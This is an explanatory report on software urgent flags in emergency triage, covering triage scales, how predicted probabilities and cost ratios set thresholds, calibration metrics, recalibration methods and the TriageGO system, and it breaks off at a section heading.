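# Urgent Flags Triggered by Predicted Risk in AI-Assisted Emergency Triage: Benefits, Miscalibration and Oversight

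## How a predicted probability becomes an urgent flag

An urgent flag is an automatic signal from hospital software that staff should evaluate a patient sooner. The software raises it when a model's estimate of the chance that the patient has a dangerous condition, or will soon develop one, reaches a preset threshold. Many of these flags operate in emergency departments, where patients arrive in no particular order, usually without a known diagnosis, and often faster than doctors can see them. The flags add to triage, which departments used long before they had such software.

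### Triage and its two errors

*Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint policy of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), defines triage as a rapid evaluation of acuity, or urgency, that determines the order in which staff see patients or where they see them. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) state that the assessment should generally take no more than two to five minutes and is not meant to reach a diagnosis. Usually, a nurse considers the presenting problem, general appearance and, for nearly everyone, vital signs, and then assigns an urgency level.

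The common triage scales have five levels, which tend to be more reliable than three. The review *Manchester Triage System* lists four of these scales: the Manchester system itself, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, the Australasian Triage Scale and the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which most US departments use. The meaning of a level varies between scales. On the Australasian scale, each category has a maximum wait. Category 1 patients need care at once, and the limits for categories 2 to 5 are 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024).

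The ESI sorts patients into five levels but sets no waiting times. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes four questions that the nurse works through in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, which means level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, any of which means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. None means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if they are outside set limits, which for an adult are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Levels 1 and 2 therefore reflect danger,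 while levels 3 to 5 mostly reflect expected workload.

A nurse can assign a patient less urgency than the condition warrants, which is under-triage, or more, which is over-triage. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care teaches that under-triage endangers the patient and over-triage endangers the others who are waiting. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, describe how under-triage can lengthen a patient's wait because staff take others first. The longer wait matters most in conditions where delay worsens the outcome, such as a brain bleed or a tear in the wall of the aorta. The harm of over-triage is harder to trace to a case because it comes as small delays for other patients in the waiting room. An urgent flag that moves one patient up the queue moves others down, so it can correct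 an under-triage or cause an over-triage.

This report uses the term "urgent flag", which has only one meaning, when software marks a patient as urgent. People sometimes call this "fast-tracking", but in many emergency departments that phrase means nearly the opposite. In the Victorian Department of Health's *Improving patient flow* (2025), a guide for Australian hospitals, the fast track is a separate stream with its own protected beds for people with uncomplicated problems, such as minor wounds, skin infections or migraines. Its suggested criteria exclude unstable patients. Yet *Triage and hospitalization outcomes in the geriatric population of an emergency department* gives heart attack and stroke protocols as examples of "fast-track pathways". A nurse who hears that a patient is "for fast track" could therefore expect either a sprained ankle or a stroke.

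### One patient, from arrival to response

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman comes in after two days of weakness and a cough. She is alert, with a temperature of 38.4 °C, a heart rate of 104, a breathing rate of 20 and an oxygen saturation of 94%. The triage nurse expects her to need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which makes her an ESI level 3. Her heart rate is just over the limit, so the nurse reconsiders the level but leaves it unchanged.

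The model uses the same entries in the electronic record. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose inputs are age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. None of these inputs records that the woman looks grey and is leaning on her daughter. A mistyped heart rate or a vague chief complaint goes straight into the estimate, so a person can already intervene at this stage by measuring again or correcting the entry.

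The model is a formula that its developers fitted to records of past patients with known outcomes. In logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model, each finding *x* has a weight *b*. The weighted findings and a constant, *b*₀, add up to *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and the predicted probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Machine-learning models can replace the sum with a far more flexible function, but they still output a probability between 0 and 1.

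The event that the probability refers to depends on what the developers could find in the records. Levin and colleagues, for instance, defined their "critical care" outcome as death in hospital or admission to intensive care, which is a workable but imperfect proxy for being critically ill.

Suppose the model gives the 71-year-old woman a 0.14 probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.10, and the software flags any patient at or above it, so it flags her. If her estimate had been 0.09, the software would have shown the nurse nothing, and the nurse could not have distinguished her from a patient with an estimate of 0.001.

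Human judgment matters most in setting the threshold, which people choose long before a patient arrives and apply to every patient. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice should rest on medical rather than statistical grounds, specifically on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. It allows that limited resources may also play a part. Triage nurses work under a stricter rule. The Emergency Nurses Association calls it dangerous for colleagues to press them to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded. A hospital that raises its threshold to spare busy staff does nearly the same thing, but less visibly.

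A flag's effect depends on how the hospital has set it up. In the mildest form, it only advises the triage nurse. A message on the screen suggests triage level 2, perhaps with reasons, and nothing changes for the patient unless the nurse agrees. A flag can also reorder a queue, moving a patient up the list of people waiting for a doctor or a scan up the list a radiologist reads. That change happens automatically, and someone has to notice it to undo it. The doctor or radiologist still gets to everyone eventually, so a false alarm mostly makes other patients wait longer.

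Other flags page a specialist, sometimes before anyone at the bedside has asked for help. The specialist reviews the case and can stand down, but their work has been interrupted. The most disruptive flags summon a team of clinicians, who leave other patients to come to this one. A hospital can have someone, such as a nurse, review each alert and decide whether to call the specialist or team. This catches some false alarms but delays the response to true ones.

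Nurses can correct a wrong flag more easily than a missing one. They can dismiss a flag that looks wrong, but when no flag appears they have to raise the patient's level unprompted, and it is easy to take the lack of a flag as reassurance. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Alert fatigue is the opposite tendency, in which staff who have seen many false alerts begin to ignore true ones as well. Staff can still raise a patient's level through ordinary re-triage, which the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine wants for any waiting patient whose condition changes or about whom staff learn something relevant.

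### When a number is a probability

A figure that software displays as 0.14, 14% or 14 out of 100 is a probability only if it agrees with what happens. Among patients to whom the model gives 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the condition or go on to develop it. This agreement is called calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) complain in *Calibration* that researchers check it far less often than they check whether a model ranks patients well. Calibration is a property of groups, so nobody can establish afterwards whether 14% was right or wrong for the 71-year-old woman.

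Some models produce a score that only ranks patients by risk. A patient who scores 60 is rated as more at risk than one who scores 30, but not necessarily twice as much, and the score does not mean a 60% chance of having the condition. A hospital can still base a flag on such a score by choosing the cut-off that would have produced a tolerable number of alerts among past patients. If it wants to flag patients with at least a 10% risk, however, it cannot simply set the cut-off at 10. It must first find out how often the condition occurs at each score, which turns the score into a probability. The same caution applies to scores between 0 and 1. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* warns that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 does not put different models at an equivalent operating point.

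As Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute probabilities over sequences of words, not over what happens to patients. Two direct ways to get a risk estimate from such a model are to ask whether the patient has sepsis and read off the probability it gives to "yes" as against "no", or to ask it to write a percentage. Either figure may match observed frequencies, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee a match, so someone has to test it on patients, as with any other score.

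The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on what it refers to. In "I am 90% sure this is not a stroke", the 90% is confidence in the answer, and even if it were perfectly calibrated, it would leave a one in ten chance of a stroke, which is a reason to hurry. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which studies this kind of confidence in models that answer questions about medical images, warns that a model that expresses 90% confidence while being right less than half the time actively misleads clinicians. Low confidence may mean only that the patient has not yet said enough, and *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) treats whether there is enough information as a separate question from which care to choose. Confidence expressed in words is less precise because, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes, people vary widely in what they take the same phrase to mean.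 Using numbers does not fully solve this problem, since clinicians can struggle to interpret them too.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In this invented example, 1,000 patients pass through triage, 100 of them have the condition, and the model and its threshold sort them as follows.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
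| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get a flag (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't get a flag (810 of 900, or 90%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right (80 of 170, or 47%). Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV more clinically relevant than the other two because it starts from the flag, which the nurse can see, rather than from whether the patient has the condition, which nobody knows at triage. All three figures apply to a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed patients and add to the 90 false alarms.

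Discrimination, by contrast, is measured without a threshold. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher figure to a patient drawn at random from the 100 with the condition than to one drawn at random from the 900 without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the figures matters. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every predicted probability by 100, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. In the hospital with the 0.10 threshold, though, no patient could then score above 0.01, so the flag would never go off, however high the AUROC.

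The table does not show calibration either, because it omits the predicted probabilities. A first check is to add them up. If the model is right on average, the 1,000 probabilities sum to about 100, the number of patients who have the condition. If they sum to 200, the model is overestimating risk about twofold, and patients whose real risk is nearer 5% may be triggering a flag meant for 10%. A fuller check repeats the comparison at each level of predicted risk, since a model can overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others, yet have the correct total.

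Now make the condition rare. Let 10 patients in 1,000 have it instead of 100, and keep sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%. The flag finds 8 of the 10. It also goes off for 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people, so the PPV is 8 out of 107, or 7.5%. In general, with *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *π* for the share of patients who have the condition,

PPV = *Se* × *π* / (*Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)).

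When *π* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. At one case in 1,000 patients, the PPV drops to 0.8%. To return to a PPV of 50% with 10 cases in 1,000, false alarms would have to fall from 99 to 8, which requires a specificity of about 99.2%.

The model still tells patients apart as well as before, and its flag is still informative. When 10 in 1,000 patients have the condition, a patient's chance of having it goes from 1% before the model runs to 7.5% with a flag and about 0.2% without one. But there are now about thirteen flags for each case found. A hospital might well accept that if each flag prompts a second look by a triage nurse, but not if each one calls out a team.

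## A worked example of setting a threshold and of getting it wrong

The hospital in the previous example flagged patients with a predicted probability of 0.10 or more. Whoever chose that threshold also decided, knowingly or not, how many false alarms finding one case is worth. A short calculation connects the two, and it applies to any flag based on a probability.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

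Suppose a patient has probability *p* of having the condition. If the software flags the patient, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of C_FP. If it raises no flag, it misses a case with probability *p*, at a cost of C_FN. "Cost" here means harm of any kind, such as a longer wait for someone else, an interrupted specialist or a death. On average, flagging does no more harm than not flagging when

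(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If it is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The 10% threshold that triggered the 71-year-old woman's flag implies that *r* is 9.

The rule comes from clinical decision analysis, where Pauker and Kassirer derived it for a doctor deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and *H* is how much worse off it leaves a patient who does not. Substituting C_FN for *B* and C_FP for *H* makes the two formulas identical. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the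 option of ordering a test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor does nothing further below the "testing" threshold, tests between the two, and treats at once above the "test-treatment" threshold. An urgent flag leads to an evaluation and not directly to treatment, so its threshold resembles the testing threshold. A hospital can reasonably set it well below the probability at which anyone would start treatment.

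Thinking in terms of *B* also helps to show that the harm of a missed case includes only what an earlier evaluation would have prevented. Staff usually still reach an unflagged patient, but later. If the delay makes little difference, a missing flag does little harm, even when the disease is deadly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but has a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, a patient's risk must be at least 10% for the benefit to match the harm. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough.

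Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend this second calculation, harm divided by relative risk reduction, when the "disease" is the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. The classic formula would then count the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. Models that predict death or admission to intensive care, like the one Levin and colleagues describe, come close to this case. To use the calculation for these models, a hospital needs a rough estimate of how many of those deaths and admissions an earlier evaluation would prevent.

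Vickers and colleagues suggest finding the cost ratio by asking doctors a question they can answer, such as how many biopsies they would be willing to do to find one aggressive cancer. Ten biopsies means nine unnecessary ones, which gives a ratio of 9 and a threshold of 10%. For a model that helps to plan surgery for ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply the rule in reverse to infer a chatbot's cost ratio from its decisions. They argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city department and a remote clinic can reasonably differ.

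The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, that a false alarm does the same harm for every patient at every hour, and that staff can see everyone the software flags. An invented case can show how much harm results when these assumptions fail.

### Ten thousand visits

An emergency department receives 10,000 patients, of whom 320 have the condition. Its model is perfectly calibrated and sorts the patients into five groups.

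| Predicted and true risk | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 | 5,970 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 320 | 9,680 |

The hospital judges a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so it sets the threshold at 5%. The software flags the 8%, 25% and 60% groups, which total 1,500 patients. Of these, 240 have the condition, for a PPV of 16% and a sensitivity of 75%. The 80 missed cases are among the 8,500 unflagged patients, whose individual risk is low.

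The hospital was willing to accept up to 19 false alarms per case among patients right at the threshold. Across all flagged patients it gets only about five (1,260 for 240 cases), because most of them have predicted risks well above the threshold. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the threshold is too high. The useful figure is the number of false alarms per case among the flags that a change of threshold would add or remove.

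Lowering the threshold to 1% adds the 2% group. The software then flags 4,000 patients and catches 290 cases, but the extra 2,500 flags catch only 50 of those cases, with 49 false alarms for each one. Raising the threshold to 20% leaves 500 flags and 160 caught cases. Staff handle 920 fewer false alarms, but the software misses another 80 cases, or one for every 11.5 false alarms avoided. By the hospital's own ratio, both changes are worse than keeping the original threshold.

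Any cost ratio between 11.5 and 49 would produce the same 1,500 flags, so the clinicians in this example need not agree on exactly 19. A real model spreads patients more evenly across risk levels, so every small change in the threshold changes whether someone is flagged. A hospital can still check how much its flags would change across the range of ratios its staff would defend.

### The same ranking with the wrong probabilities

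Now suppose the model overstates everyone's odds threefold. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a patient with a true risk of 25% has odds of 1 to 3. The model triples these to 1 to 1, and the software shows 50%. It shows 20.7% for the 8% group, 5.8% for the 2% group and 1.5% for the lowest-risk group. The threshold is still 5%, so the 2% group is now above it. The software flags 4,000 patients, and the PPV falls to 7.25%.

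If the model instead divides the odds by three, the 25% group gets 10% and the 60% group gets 33%, so both groups are still flagged. The 8% group gets 2.8% and is no longer flagged. The software flags 500 patients and misses 160 cases, twice as many as before.

These are the same results as moving the threshold to 1% and to 20%. Miscalibration of this kind changes how heavily the hospital weighs a missed case against a false alarm, without anyone deciding to. With the overstated odds, the hospital flags everyone whose true risk is above about 1.7%, as if a missed case were 57 times as bad as a false alarm. With the understated odds, the effective threshold is 13.6%, as if a missed case were only 6.3 times as bad.

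All three versions rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, 0.87. A hospital that asked the vendor only for that figure would not detect a problem. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example in *Calibration*, from a validation of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

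### Cost and net benefit

Measured in false alarms, the total harm from a policy is 19 times the number of missed cases plus the number of false alarms. For the calibrated model at a 5% threshold, that is 19 × 80 + 1,260 = 2,780.

Medical researchers more often report net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 in *Decision curve analysis*. It counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into cases at the exchange rate that the threshold *t* implies:

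net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

At a threshold of 5%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms offset the benefit of one found case. The calibrated model's net benefit is (240 − 1,260/19)/10,000, or 0.0174, which is equivalent to finding 174 cases in 10,000 visits with no false alarms. The table applies the hospital's chosen ratio of 19 to every policy.

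| Policy | Flags | Cases missed | False alarms | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 5% threshold | 1,500 | 80 | 1,260 | 2,780 | 0.0174 |
| Calibrated, 1% threshold | 4,000 | 30 | 3,710 | 4,280 | 0.0095 |
| Calibrated, 20% threshold | 500 | 160 | 340 | 3,380 | 0.0142 |
| Odds tripled, 5% threshold | 4,000 | 30 | 3,710 | 4,280 | 0.0095 |
| Odds divided by three, 5% threshold | 500 | 160 | 340 | 3,380 | 0.0142 |
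| Flag everyone | 10,000 | 0 | 9,680 | 9,680 | −0.0189 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 320 | 0 | 6,080 | 0 |

The table includes the last two rows because a hospital can adopt either policy without buying software. Vickers and colleagues insist that a model has to beat both policies to justify its use. A decision curve repeats the comparison at every threshold someone might reasonably choose.

Both miscalibrated versions still beat having no model, but only overstating risk can make a model worse than none. A model that understates risk flags only patients whose true risk is above the threshold, so its flags are worth raising, and at worst it flags nobody. A model that inflated the odds elevenfold would put even the 0.5% group above the threshold, and the software would flag all 10,000 patients at a cost of 9,680.

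Accuracy, the share of patients the software classifies correctly, gives the opposite ranking: 86.6% for the calibrated model, 95% for the version that misses half the cases, and 96.8% for flagging no one. A missed case and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, but a 5% threshold makes sense only if a missed case is much worse.

### More flags than urgent slots

None of these costs account for a crowded department. Suppose the department has 200 visits a day, so the 10,000 visits take 50 days, and staff can quickly see up to 40 flagged patients a day. On an average day, 6.4 patients have the condition.

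The calibrated model with the 5% threshold raises 30 flags a day, including 4.8 true cases, and staff have a slot for every flagged patient. The version with tripled odds raises 80 flags a day, including 5.8 true cases, but staff can see only half of the flagged patients in time. If they see them in an order unrelated to risk, they reach 2.9 true cases a day in time, fewer than with the calibrated model. Even the version that understates risk does slightly better, with 10 flags and 3.2 true cases a day.

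Once flags outnumber slots, the number of cases that staff see quickly is the number of slots times the PPV, here 40 × 7.25%. Every further flag that lowers the PPV then does harm, even if it marks a patient who would merit an early look in a quieter department. C_FP in the original rule is no longer fixed, because the 41st flag may take a slot from someone sicker.

Staff could also see the flagged patients in order of predicted probability. The 40 slots would then go to the 60%, 25% and 8% groups and to ten patients from the 2% group. These 40 patients would include 5.0 true cases a day. The tripled odds would do no harm, because the ranking is still correct. But patients arrive throughout the day, and a nurse at ten in the morning can rank only the people already waiting. Many systems also show a flag as either on or off, so staff can't tell from the flag whether a patient is at 6% or 80%.

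### Measuring calibration

Once a hospital knows which patients had the condition, it can check whether its model overstates or understates risk. The simplest measure divides the number of observed cases by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The model predicts 722 cases when its odds are tripled and 128 when they are divided by three. Since 320 cases occur, the ratios are 0.44 and 2.5. When Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women, they found 23% more cancers than it predicted, despite its AUROC of 0.91.

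The calibration intercept and slope come from a small logistic regression that uses the model's own output as its only input:

log odds of the condition = *a* + *b* × log odds according to the model.

The analyst fixes *b* at 1 to obtain the intercept *a*. An intercept of 0 means predictions are right on average, a negative intercept means they are too high, and a positive intercept means they are too low. The intercept is −1.10, the natural logarithm of 1/3, for the model with tripled odds and +1.10 for the other version.

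To obtain the slope, the analyst lets *b* vary. The slope should be 1, as it is in all three versions of the invented model. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its development data. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, which tested predictions for 18 respiratory pathogens, reports an average slope of 0.41 and an average intercept of −2.65, with both fitted together. In a model with those values, a prediction of 50% would correspond to an observed frequency of about 7%.

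Intercept and slope summarize miscalibration in only two numbers, so they can miss errors concentrated in the middle of the range. A reliability plot, also called a calibration plot, shows predicted probability against observed frequency, either for groups of patients or as a smooth curve. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Van Calster and colleagues regard the plot as the key tool because it shows where along the range a model goes wrong and in which direction. But it needs more data. They cite a minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise curve. The invented department would collect 200 cases in about a month. If the condition affected one visitor in 1,000, collecting them would take nearly three years.

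The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It reflects both discrimination and calibration, and lower is better. When the condition is rare, even a useless model gets a low score. Giving all 10,000 patients the average risk of 3.2% yields a score of 0.0310. The calibrated model scores 0.0251, but the one with tripled odds scores 0.0301, hardly better than using the average. In the study of respiratory pathogens, the average Brier score was 0.084, barely better than the 0.085 that would have come from predicting each pathogen's overall frequency.

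Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of patients in its bin. The version that divides the odds by three has an ECE of 0.019, or about two percentage points, but misses twice as many cases as the calibrated version. Its ECE is small because most patients have such low risks that even a threefold error in their odds changes the predicted probability by only a fraction of a percentage point, and these patients make up most of the weight in the average.

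The choice of bins can hide more errors. With the usual ten bins of equal width, the first covers risks from 0 to 10%, which includes the 5% threshold and 9,500 of the 10,000 patients. Suppose a model gave all 9,500 their average risk of 1.7% and was right about the rest. Its ECE would be zero, but it would miss the 80 cases in the 8% group. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always predicts the average frequency gets a perfect ECE. Bins at the high end contain few patients, so their estimates vary widely by chance, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns.

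*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* instead uses bins with equal numbers of patients, so none are empty. But in the invented department, ten such bins would put patients with predicted risks of 8%, 25% and 60% together in the top bin. A hospital is better off checking directly whether patients with predictions close to its threshold have the condition about as often as the model predicts.

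An average can also cover several conditions. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examined models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The overall ECE was low, but the models were severely miscalibrated for individual conditions, especially the less common ones. A hospital that flags only one of a model's conditions needs the calibration figures for that condition.

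### Why a model fails at a new hospital

A sound model's odds can easily be wrong by a factor of three when it is used at a hospital where the condition is more or less common than where it was developed. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds are the odds of the condition among all patients, multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's findings. Logistic regression includes the overall odds in its constant, *b*₀, which stays the same when the model is moved to another hospital.

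Suppose that developers fitted the model at a referral hospital where 9% of patients have the condition, compared with 3.2% in the invented department. The overall odds are about 1 to 10 at the hospital and 1 to 30 in the department. If patients with the condition have the same findings in both places, and so do patients without it, the model will overstate every patient's odds in the department threefold. A model fitted at a hospital with a prevalence of 1.1% would understate them threefold.

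In practice the findings differ too, so a hospital cannot work out the error from the two prevalences alone. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that its developers built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The model overestimated risk there, with an intercept of −1.04, although one would expect it to underestimate risk where prevalence is higher. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Hospitals differ as well in how they measure things, which patients other doctors refer to them and how they treat people. These factors can change within one hospital over time.

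When a model is used on a new population, its errors can be largest for rare conditions. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* reports that its model's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.12 to 0.21 when the model was applied without adjustment to patients in Ningbo, China. The errors were largest for the two least common diagnoses there, one of which was heart attack, and only 18% of the model's positive results for heart attack were correct. The paper concludes that the model would need local recalibration, a review of its thresholds and testing on new patients before anyone used it to support decisions.

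### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair, called intercept updating, changes only the model's constant term. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, add a single number to every patient's log odds, chosen so that the average prediction equals the observed frequency in a local sample. For the model with tripled odds, that number is −1.10, and it corrects the predictions for all five groups exactly. Because this method estimates only one quantity, it needs relatively little data. In the invented department, 50 cases, or eight days' worth, would be enough to estimate the correction to the odds to within roughly a third either way, which is precise enough to remove most of a threefold error. Intercept updating cannot fix predictions that are too extreme, because it moves all the log odds by the same amount.

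Platt scaling estimates both the slope and the intercept, using the same regression that measures them, and replaces each prediction with the regression's output. This can make extreme predictions more moderate. Because it estimates two quantities, it needs more cases than intercept updating, and those cases must cover the whole range of risk. Fifty cases with predictions near 5% would provide almost no information about the slope. Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration, a nearly identical method, to the ovarian tumour model. The calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal and sensitivity rose, but specificity and PPV fell. Accuracy also fell markedly, so a hospital that judged the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it.

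Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, use isotonic regression to turn a classifier's raw scores into calibrated probabilities. The method assumes no particular shape for the error. It orders patients by score and, wherever the condition becomes less frequent as the score rises, merges neighbouring patients into groups until the frequency never falls. Each patient's calibrated probability is the frequency of the condition in their group.

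Isotonic regression can correct a bulge that Platt scaling would leave, but each part of the risk range needs enough patients of its own. In eight days the invented department would see about 16 people from the 60% group, too few to tell 60% from 40% with any confidence. Isotonic regression in effect draws a calibration curve, which requires 200 patients with the condition and 200 without, so those numbers are a sensible minimum for it too.

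Intercept updating and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep patients in the same order, as does isotonic regression, except that it creates ties. So none of them can fix a model that ranks patients badly. To improve the ranking, a hospital has to re-estimate the weights of the individual findings. The Innsbruck researchers did this and got better calibration, but they had more than 2,000 patients with the disease.

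A hospital can also move the threshold without correcting the probabilities. Yamin and colleagues propose choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost in a modest sample of locally reviewed cases. With tripled odds, a threshold of 13.6% on the displayed risk would produce the same 1,500 flags as a threshold of 5% on the true risk. The approach works as long as the ranking is informative and the relationship between displayed and actual risk stays stable. However, the displayed figures remain wrong, and a nurse who reads 21% for a patient whose risk is 8% may act on it.

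All these methods depend on local outcomes, which are easiest to get for patients whom staff investigated. If someone goes home unflagged and is admitted to another hospital with sepsis two days later, the first hospital may record that patient as healthy. The recalibrated model will then understate risk in the group where missed cases occur.

Li and colleagues found another danger when they applied a prevalence correction to lung cancer patients, about 23% of whom had the event that the model predicted. Their system either released patients without review, flagged them as urgent or left them for ordinary human review. After the correction, fewer patients needed review, an apparent improvement that came from releasing more people, some of whom went on to have the event. The researchers could see this because they had divided the local patients into three sets, one for fitting the correction,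 one for setting the thresholds and one for counting the released patients who had the event. The split also showed how few events they had. When they set a separate threshold for patients with the event, the system sent nearly everyone back to human review.

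## TriageGO: predicted risks turned into triage levels

TriageGO is commercial software that recommends a triage level for each patient who arrives at an emergency department. A recommendation of level 1 or 2 works as an urgent flag, but the software can also recommend a less urgent level than a nurse would have assigned. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it. Hinson (2023), one of the developers, writes that the emergency department there has used it in place of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) since 2017. Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, now sells it.

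The developers wanted to fix two weaknesses of the ESI: frequent mistriage and too many patients in the middle level. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) cites a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 US hospitals, in which nurses using the ESI mistriaged one patient in three, with Black patients among those at particularly high risk. Only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilizing treatment got level 1 or 2. Nurses put 50 to 70% of patients at level 3, and these patients often wait longest, while staff see the most urgent patients within minutes and the least urgent often go to the fast track.

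### From three probabilities to one level

TriageGO uses models trained separately for each hospital. They use the information collected on arrival to estimate each patient's probability of three outcomes. Levin and colleagues define these as critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next), and admission to hospital. The models are random forests, which average the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of simple splits, such as whether the heart rate is above 110.

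The software then compares the probabilities with thresholds. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.

The hospital treating the 71-year-old woman with a cough and a heart rate of 104 might set the threshold for level 2 at a 3% risk of critical care. If the models estimate her risk at 4% for critical care, 0.3% for emergency surgery and 60% for admission, the software recommends level 2. If her risk of critical care were 2%, it would recommend level 3 because she is likely to be admitted, and raising her probability of admission to 95% would not change the level.

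The hospital must therefore choose several thresholds, each based on how much worse it considers one error than the other. At the boundary between levels 2 and 3, it weighs a delay for a critically ill patient against an unnecessary rush. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, it weighs a long wait for someone with a minor problem against sending a sick person to an area meant for minor problems. Each model has to be calibrated near its own thresholds, and training on local records makes this easier.

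TriageGO also changes what the lower levels mean. A nurse using ESI who expects a young man with stomach pain to need blood tests and a scan puts him at level 3, because those are two kinds of resource. TriageGO may recommend level 4 for the same man if he will probably go home. Some patients therefore move out of level 3 because the definition has changed, and they would do so even if the software were no better than nurses at recognizing serious illness.

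The recommendation appears in the nurse's usual software within seconds, with reasons in plain language. A method called Shapley Additive Explanations produces these reasons by calculating how much each finding raised or lowered the prediction. If a high heart rate accounts for most of a patient's estimated risk, the nurse knows to check that measurement first. The nurse makes the final decision and can assign a different level.

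### Before and after in three departments

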